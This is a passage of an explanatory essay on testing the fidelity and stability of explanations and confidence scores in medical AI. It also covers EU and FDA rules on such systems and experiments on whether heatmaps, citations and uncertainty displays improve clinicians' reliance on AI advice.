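Lago and colleagues recommend testing in this order because stored data are enough for the first three criteria, whereas usefulness requires medical professionals, who are expensive. These professionals should therefore evaluate an explanation method only after it has passed the other tests. Lago and colleagues also propose a scorecard for each method that lists its test results, its intended user and task, its assumptions and the cases in which it fails.

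The researchers tried out the first three criteria on 150 simulated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were simulated, the location of each lesion was known with certainty. The network had been trained on images of fatty breasts with lesions of 7 millimetres in radius, on which it reached a perfect AUC, so the researchers made the task harder by testing it on 5-millimetre lesions. They compared two heatmap methods, Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM. Eigen-CAM displays the main pattern in the network's internal activity, while Ablation-CAM removes parts of the network one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the prediction.

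When the researchers changed the radiation dose or rotated the images, the heatmaps changed noticeably, although the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM's hottest regions matched the lesions much better than Eigen-CAM's did. To test fidelity, the researchers covered the part of each image that the heatmap marked as hottest and ran the image through the network again. Accuracy fell when they covered Ablation-CAM's regions but not when they covered Eigen-CAM's, so the network had probably not depended on Eigen-CAM's regions.

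Lago and colleagues present a mammogram as an example of high fidelity because covering the hottest region greatly changed the heatmap, even though the prediction stayed the same. This example is less convincing than their others because they also describe a test in which removing the most important feature should change the model's output more than removing any other. The unchanged prediction is evidence against the heatmap's fidelity under that test, unless the model's underlying score fell.

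Testing plausibility before fidelity can also leave a flawed classifier in use. Suppose the heatmaps for the collapsed-lung classifier highlight the chest drain. They are implausible, because a radiologist would look for the edge of the lung, but they are faithful, because the classifier does rely on the drain. Lago and colleagues recognise that this can happen, and give the example of a map that highlights patient information in the background of an image because a flawed classifier relied on it. Yet a company that followed their order would reject the heatmap method as implausible before testing its fidelity, and might keep the classifier. Testing fidelity first would show that the heatmaps are faithful and that the fault is in the model.

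As the review of radiology studies described earlier found, researchers rarely carry out such tests.

The CLIX-M checklist has 14 items and covers more kinds of explanation. For some items, clinicians rate explanations on four-point scales, such as "very irrelevant" to "very relevant". Item 6, "confidence", concerns confidence in the explanation, which developers measure by resampling and retraining. For a model based on patient records, the developers could draw 200 random samples, each containing 70 per cent of the records, and rank the inputs by importance in each. If lactate came first in 160 samples and second in 40, its average rank would be 1.2.

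These rankings summarise all the patients. Lactate can reliably rank first overall even when the scores for the woman with pneumonia vary widely, so her doctor would need a separate range for her. The checklist has no item on whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

Item 7 covers explanation stability more directly. Developers report how much explanations depend on design choices, whether different methods pick the same inputs across all patients, and whether those methods agree on the direction of an input's effect for each patient. Item 8, on robustness, is weaker. Developers who combine several explanation methods only have to describe how they did so, and don't have to do any perturbation testing.

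CLIX-M also recommends that the main display show only inputs that are highly relevant and that clinicians can act on. Length of stay, for example, may predict that a patient will deteriorate, but a doctor can't shorten the days already spent in hospital. Leaving out such inputs keeps the screen simple but makes the explanation incomplete. If the hospital hid the pneumonia patient's age for this reason, the remaining scores would account for only 15 of the 19 percentage points between her risk and the average.

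### Artificial noise and clinical variation

Most perturbation tests use changes that take one line of code. The usual choice is to add random noise to every pixel, which produces images that are not much like real X-rays.

Much of the noise in an X-ray comes from random variation in the number of photons that reach each point of the detector. If the average is *N*, the count typically varies by √*N*, so the relative noise is 1/√*N*. The noise is 1 per cent where 10,000 photons get through the air-filled lung, and 5 per cent where only 400 get through the heart and spine. A test that adds 2 per cent noise everywhere therefore adds too much to the lungs and too little to the heart. Halving the dose would multiply the relative noise by √2, to 1.4 per cent in the lungs and 7.1 per cent behind the heart.

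A patient's position also changes how a collapsed lung looks on an X-ray. When the patient is lying down, the leaked air rises to the front of the chest instead of the top of the lung. Adding noise to an X-ray of a standing patient can't reproduce this difference, so the company has to collect X-rays of patients lying down.

The mammography study by Lago and colleagues varies the radiation dose, which is a realistic perturbation. Doing this in a simulation lets researchers image the same breast twice without exposing anyone to extra radiation. The study also illustrates instability with an image rotated by 50 degrees. This test is doubtful because patients would normally move far less, and a heatmap that fails at 50 degrees might still be stable under small rotations.

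Missing data raise a similar difficulty because readings can be missing for different reasons. At one hospital, doctors may skip the lactate test for patients who look well, so a missing reading is a sign of low risk. At another, readings may be missing because the laboratory is closed at night, which is unrelated to the patient's condition. Developers of the pneumonia model could delete a fifth of the lactate readings at random and measure how much worse the model performs, but this resembles the second hospital more than the first. Bakumenko and colleagues therefore recommend testing several patterns of missing data.

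Artificial changes are still worth using because they cost almost nothing to make, they don't change the correct answer, and developers can increase them until the model fails. But the results are misleading if a company reports them as evidence of how the device will behave on a ward. Real pairs of images are better evidence of that, though they are much scarcer.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these properties in "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI medical devices count as high-risk because device law already requires an outside body to assess them. Some devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as certain low-risk ones, can fall outside the high-risk rules.

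The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployers (here, the hospital) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity levels that the provider has tested, and any known circumstances that could affect them. The provider has to describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so the collapsed-lung classifier could probably comply without a heatmap, as long as radiologists can interpret its flags.

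The European Commission's text of *Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies, which roughly corresponds to stability. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their output, including, where appropriate, through measures against adversarial examples. It is unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" covers the dermatologist in the earlier scenario, who is entitled to send photographs to an insurer but alters one before sending it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

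Article 15 does not mention calibration or uncertainty. The provider must choose relevant accuracy metrics and declare the system's accuracy, but some of these metrics, such as the AUC, do not measure calibration.

The table compares the Act with the three research proposals. "Absent" means that the document has no specific provision for the property.

| Property | EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Bakumenko and colleagues | Lago and colleagues | CLIX-M |
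|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Required | Recommended | Recommended, as part of usefulness | Recommended |
| Stability of predictions | Required in general terms | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Explanation stability | Absent | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Robustness (narrow sense) | Required in general terms | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Robustness (wider sense) | Partly required | Recommended | Absent | Absent |
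| Calibration | Absent | Recommended | Absent | Absent |

None of these requirements applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies them from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A device on the market before then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

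The requirements may also be narrowed before they apply. The amendment allows the Commission to limit several of them, including Articles 13 and 15, where device law offers equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) put forward a broader change. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

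In the United States, FDA guidance makes nonbinding recommendations. The FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans that describe future changes to a device, so that the manufacturer can make them without a new application each time. If a manufacturer intends to retrain a classifier every year, the plan should include a patient-by-patient comparison of the old and new versions, because two versions with the same sensitivity can miss different patients.

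The FDA has moved slowly on broader guidance for AI devices, which covers their whole life cycle and what manufacturers should submit. An FDA agenda placed the final version on its "B-list" of lower priorities. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August asking how it should evaluate devices based on generative AI, which includes language models, before sale and monitor them afterwards.

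Scientific journals have their own standards, such as TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Researchers who follow it report both a model's calibration and how well it ranks patients. The checklist covers what an article discloses, so a study of a badly calibrated model can satisfy it if the researchers publish the bad results. CLIX-M's developers argue that TRIPOD+AI and similar checklists don't fully address how to evaluate explanations.

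### Who sets the pass mark?

Words such as "appropriate" don't specify how stable or robust a device must be. In Europe, technical standards are supposed to specify this, because a system built to an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The others were still in development.

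The research proposals don't set numerical thresholds either. Lago and colleagues say that developers must justify thresholds separately for each application. Bakumenko and colleagues want developers and clinicians to decide together how uncertain a prediction must be before the system withholds it. CLIX-M bases the threshold on the intended use and recommends consulting several experts, since their reasoning can differ.

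A single limit would not suit every device. In the plan for the collapsed-lung classifier, the 5 per cent limit on changed flags allows about one affected patient a week. That may be too many if an X-ray without a flag waits six hours for a radiologist, but a hospital where radiologists read every X-ray within half an hour could accept a higher limit because a lost flag would cause little delay.

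Letting the manufacturer design all the tests is risky because the company can choose both the perturbation and the limit. If a classifier kept 99 per cent of its flags under faint pixel noise but 85 per cent on real pairs of X-rays, the company could truthfully advertise it as "99 per cent stable". If hospitals designed all the tests instead, the company would have to pass dozens of different ones, and many small hospitals have no statistician to design a test.

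A sensible division would be for standards bodies to specify the perturbations and measures for each type of device, and for clinicians to set the limit according to how a changed result would affect their patients. They should write the limit down before the test, because a team that finds changed flags in 7 per cent of patients could easily decide afterwards that 8 per cent is acceptable.

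## What do clinicians do with explanations and confidence scores?

The test plan for the collapsed-lung classifier covers what the software produces and whether radiologists understand it, but not whether their diagnoses improve. A radiologist can understand a heatmap and still follow a wrong flag. Researchers measure the effect on decisions by giving clinicians cases with known answers and comparing their diagnoses with and without the display.

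### Trust and appropriate reliance

Many experiments measure trust instead, usually by asking clinicians to rate it. A systematic review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, covered seven studies of medical imaging, and in four of them explanations were associated with higher trust. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust after seeing Grad-CAM heatmaps in 86.7 per cent of evaluations.

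More trust helps patients only if the advice deserves it. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to measure it, in which the doctor answers alone, sees the advice and answers again. Two rates summarise the result:

- The acceptance rate covers cases in which the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the doctor switched to the AI's answer.
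- The resistance rate covers cases in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the doctor kept the original answer.

Both rates should be close to 100 per cent. Suppose that, in 100 cases, a doctor and a model are both right in 60, only the model is right in 25, only the doctor is right in 10, and both are wrong in 5. If the doctor always follows the model, her accuracy rises from 70 to 85 per cent, but her resistance rate is zero and she gives up ten correct diagnoses. If both rates were 80 per cent, she would follow the model in 20 of the 25 cases where only it was right and keep her own diagnosis in 8 of the 10 where only she was right. She would then be right in 60 + 20 + 8 = 88 cases, more than either she or the model would be alone.

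An experiment has to include wrong advice to measure both rates. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice, so a participant who accepted all the advice without checking it would have scored perfectly.

### A biased model and its heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. After two cases without AI, the clinicians saw three predictions from a standard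 model and three from a deliberately biased one. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. This 2.3-point difference (the figures are rounded) was not statistically significant (95 per cent interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps could therefore have prevented more than half of the loss in accuracy or made it slightly worse.

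Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps contained clues to the bias because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To use these clues, a clinician had to notice that the bright area was bone, realise that bone is not evidence of pneumonia, and discount the prediction.

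The type of explanation also affects how physicians respond to advice. In a 2022 online experiment, 220 American physicians received simulated advice on eight chest X-rays. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. It came with either boxes around the suspicious area or a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. With correct advice, physicians who saw boxes were right in 92.8 per cent of cases and those who saw a typical X-ray in 85.3 per cent. With wrong advice, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when it came with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. They looked at each X-ray before the advice appeared but did not record a diagnosis first, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors the wrong advice caused.

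### Newer experiments with specialists

Those heatmaps and boxes show where to look but not what is there. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that also names the features it detects, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlines them on the photograph. The researchers asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation too.

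Seeing the system's diagnosis improved clinicians' accuracy, but adding an explanation produced almost no further improvement. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 per cent and their trust in the system by about 18 per cent. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63 per cent of the time without explanations and 67.9 per cent with them. That increase could be due to chance, but the result provides no evidence that explanations helped clinicians catch the system's errors.

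In a follow-up experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each and found a gain in accuracy. The classifier was more accurate than the earlier one, and the screen showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. Any of these changes could explain the different result.

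The table shows clinicians' accuracy in these experiments and in one with 35 neurosurgeons, described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

| Participants and task | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| The same clinicians, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
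| 116 clinicians, melanoma (2024) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma (2025) | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Accurate predictions helped more than the explanations. The 2025 gain of 2.8 percentage points was statistically significant, but it was less than half an image per dermatologist. Part of it may also come from a second look, because the dermatologists saw the same images twice, always with the explanation the second time. The researchers argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A control group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown how much a second look helps.

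The evidence is also weaker than the number of publications suggests. The review that describes the neurosurgeons rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight compared three kinds of explanation but tested them on people who were not medical experts.

### Citations from a language model

A language model can support its answer with sources, which a doctor can read and judge. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. In the experiment, CORA used Llama-4 Scout, an open model now well behind the best. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, then saw CORA's answer and its citations, judged whether each citation supported the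 answer, and could change their own answer.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Overall, the acceptance rate was 64.3 per cent and the resistance rate 64.6 per cent, but both depended heavily on the citations.

| The physician's view of the citations | Accepted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
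| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a wrong answer from CORA seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues reasonably call this a safety risk, but the experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused it. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so wrong answers with apparent support may have been more convincing for other reasons. The resistance rates are also imprecise because they cover only the 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong.

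The physicians had good reason to give weight to the citations. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of questions when most of the physicians who rated the citations found at least one that supported the answer, and on 65.8 per cent otherwise. Judging by the published counts, the physicians could have scored higher by relying on CORA more. It was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 per cent), so a physician who always copied its answer would have outscored the average physician who used judgement.

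This shows why a high resistance rate can't be the only aim, since a doctor who rejected all advice would score 100 per cent on resistance and gain nothing from the system. It doesn't mean that doctors should copy the model. The questions had one correct option and gave the doctors and the model the same facts, whereas a doctor with a real patient can examine the skin and ask about its history.

### Changing the confidence score

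Few experiments separate the effect of a confidence score from that of an explanation. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, for example, six ophthalmologists graded retinal photographs alone, then with a prediction and its confidence, and then with boxes around suspicious regions. Because the prediction and its confidence appeared together, the study can't measure the effect of the score alone.

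In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) examined confidence scores more directly. They asked 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with the help of a system that was about 81 per cent accurate. The system first showed only its diagnosis, then added probabilities, and later marked the suspected tumour. When its highest probability was below 90 per cent, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score. A probability of 90 per cent or more made no significant difference to trust, although the paper's abstract reports a substantial increase.

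The paper also concludes that high scores led to overreliance and lowered accuracy, but the numbers behind this look wrong. The results table lists a fall in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points for high scores (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low scores (p = 0.675). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Both results can be correct only if the second estimate was about thirty times less precise than the first, yet the two estimates are about equally precise for the other three outcomes. If someone accidentally swapped the p-values, the significant fall belongs to low scores, which the system probably gave to harder images, and the results no longer provide evidence of overreliance.

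Other experiments found small effects or none. In the 2024 melanoma experiment by Chanda and colleagues, average trust was 6.95 when the system displayed high confidence and 6.96 when it displayed low confidence. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was slightly higher when the system displayed high confidence (7.82 versus 7.69). In the 2022 chest X-ray experiment, the confidence score had no significant effect on how confident the physicians felt or how useful they found the advice. The researchers had chosen the score at random between 65 and 94 per cent, so it did not indicate whether the advice was right. They also drew more precise boxes when the score was high, so the effect of the score cannot be separated from that of the explanation.

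*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) most cleanly separates the effects of explanations and stated certainty, in a more general experiment with about 200 participants. It varied the AI's stated certainty within each of three groups, two with different explanations and one with none. Explanations did not affect how confident people were in their decisions, but the AI's stated certainty had a slight effect. On a seven-point scale, average confidence was about 5.9 when the AI was certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it wasn't. Whether the advice was correct affected people's confidence less than the AI's stated certainty did.

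People can also accept wrong predictions when they are shown an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a prediction and an uncertainty score, and agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, however, so the experts may have used the scores sensibly and been misled by them.

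### Ranges and unstable explanations

Few studies examine what clinicians do with a range around a risk, and most of them collect opinions. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses who looked at graphs of prediction intervals. The nurses gave mixed feedback on the basic predictions and disliked the simplest intervals, which they found unclear and of little clinical value. One nurse said the graphs could help with decisions if they came with more information about their accuracy.

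*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) reports a survey of clinicians on how AI systems that prescribe drugs should present uncertain cases. When the uncertainty was aleatoric, 71.0 per cent wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3 per cent wanted no recommendation. When it was epistemic, 36.9 per cent wanted the summary and 46.9 per cent wanted no recommendation. The clinicians did not see these terms, so many of them apparently recognise the difference from a description of the case. This is a good reason for software to display the two kinds separately, but the survey doesn't show that doing so improves prescribing.

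Even a plain risk estimate may have little influence on doctors' decisions. *Impact of the VTE-PREDICT calculator on clinicians' decision making in fictional patients*, a randomised trial, studied a calculator that helps doctors decide how long to treat patients after a blood clot. The calculator had little or possibly no effect on their decisions, although most of them considered it useful. Many doctors were used to working from the general risk of another clot, and 10 per cent did not find the calculator's figures credible. Adding a range to an estimate won't have much effect on doctors who don't use the estimate.

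A direct test would be simple to run. Researchers could describe the woman with pneumonia to several hundred doctors and give them all the same 24 per cent risk. They would randomly assign a third of the doctors to see no range, a third to see 22 to 26 per cent, and a third to see 8 to 58 per cent. They would then record who called the senior doctor and who repeated the lactate test. They should also include patients whose whole range lies above the threshold, since even a wide range shouldn't change the decision for those patients.

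Experiments with unstable explanations are even rarer. In the closest study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons behind recommended insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. This tests whether doctors notice a false explanation, but not what they do when the top reason changes from lactate in the morning to age in the afternoon while the predicted risk stays the same.

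### Why a display may not help

Using an explanation takes time and effort. In the 2025 melanoma experiment, Chanda and colleagues used eye tracking to count the dermatologists' fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. When dermatologists agreed with the system, they averaged 14.2 fixations per case without an explanation and 16.7 with one. When they disagreed, they averaged 19.6 and 22.7. The extra effort went partly to the cases where it was most useful, since disagreement is a sign that either the doctor or the system is wrong, but a doctor who agrees with a wrong diagnosis has no such prompt to look again.

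*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* argues that some health professionals need substantial time to understand a model before they can trust it. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI for assessing how far a cancer has spread, radiologists most trusted the explanations that followed clinical reasoning, but these also increased their mental load.

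A plausible heatmap can reassure a doctor whether or not the advice is right. Suppose a classifier's positive findings are right 80 per cent of the time, and its heatmap covers a medically sensible area for 90 per cent of the right findings and 85 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 positive findings, 72 right ones and 17 wrong ones would then have sensible-looking maps. Seeing such a map raises the probability that a finding is right from 80 to 81 per cent (72 out of 89), which doesn't justify a large increase in the doctor's confidence.

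Something similar may have happened in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a small study with kidney specialists and obstetricians. Their confidence rose significantly when they used the system and their mental load fell, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. The study attributes the added confidence to active checking. Even if that is right, checking is a weak reason to be more confident in diagnoses if it doesn't make them more accurate.

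Doctors may also read a probability as a definite diagnosis. If a screen shows "pneumonia, 55 per cent", the diagnosis is wrong for 45 of every 100 such patients, yet a doctor may remember only the word "pneumonia". Alert thresholds encourage this. If the hospital's software tells staff to call the senior doctor at 24 per cent or above, a patient at 25 per cent and one at 80 per cent trigger the same alert.

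### Explanations for other people

Defenders of explanations reply that developers and regulators can use them too, not just doctors. The checklist *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* includes an item for developers to state an explanation's purpose, and the purposes it lists include finding bias and repairing the model. For example, developers can compare the most influential inputs in correct and incorrect predictions, or check whether age or race has an unexpectedly large influence. Regulators can use the same results in an audit.

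The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues illustrates this reply. The heatmaps did not protect clinicians from the biased model, but a developer who compared many of them could have noticed that they highlighted bone and tested whether the model's predictions depended on age. The developer could then have kept the model out of the hospital.

A patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told Riley and colleagues that doctors should include the uncertainty of a prediction when they explain treatment choices. One member considered it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients who ask everything known about a model and its performance. On this view, patients are entitled to know the uncertainty range around their predicted risk even if it doesn't change what their doctor recommends.

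These are good reasons to produce explanations and uncertainty estimates, but not necessarily to show them on the doctor's screen. A company can keep the heatmaps for its own audits, and a doctor can discuss an uncertainty range with a patient without seeing it beside every alert. If the company says that a display helps doctors make better decisions, it should test that on doctors and include cases where the AI's advice is wrong.
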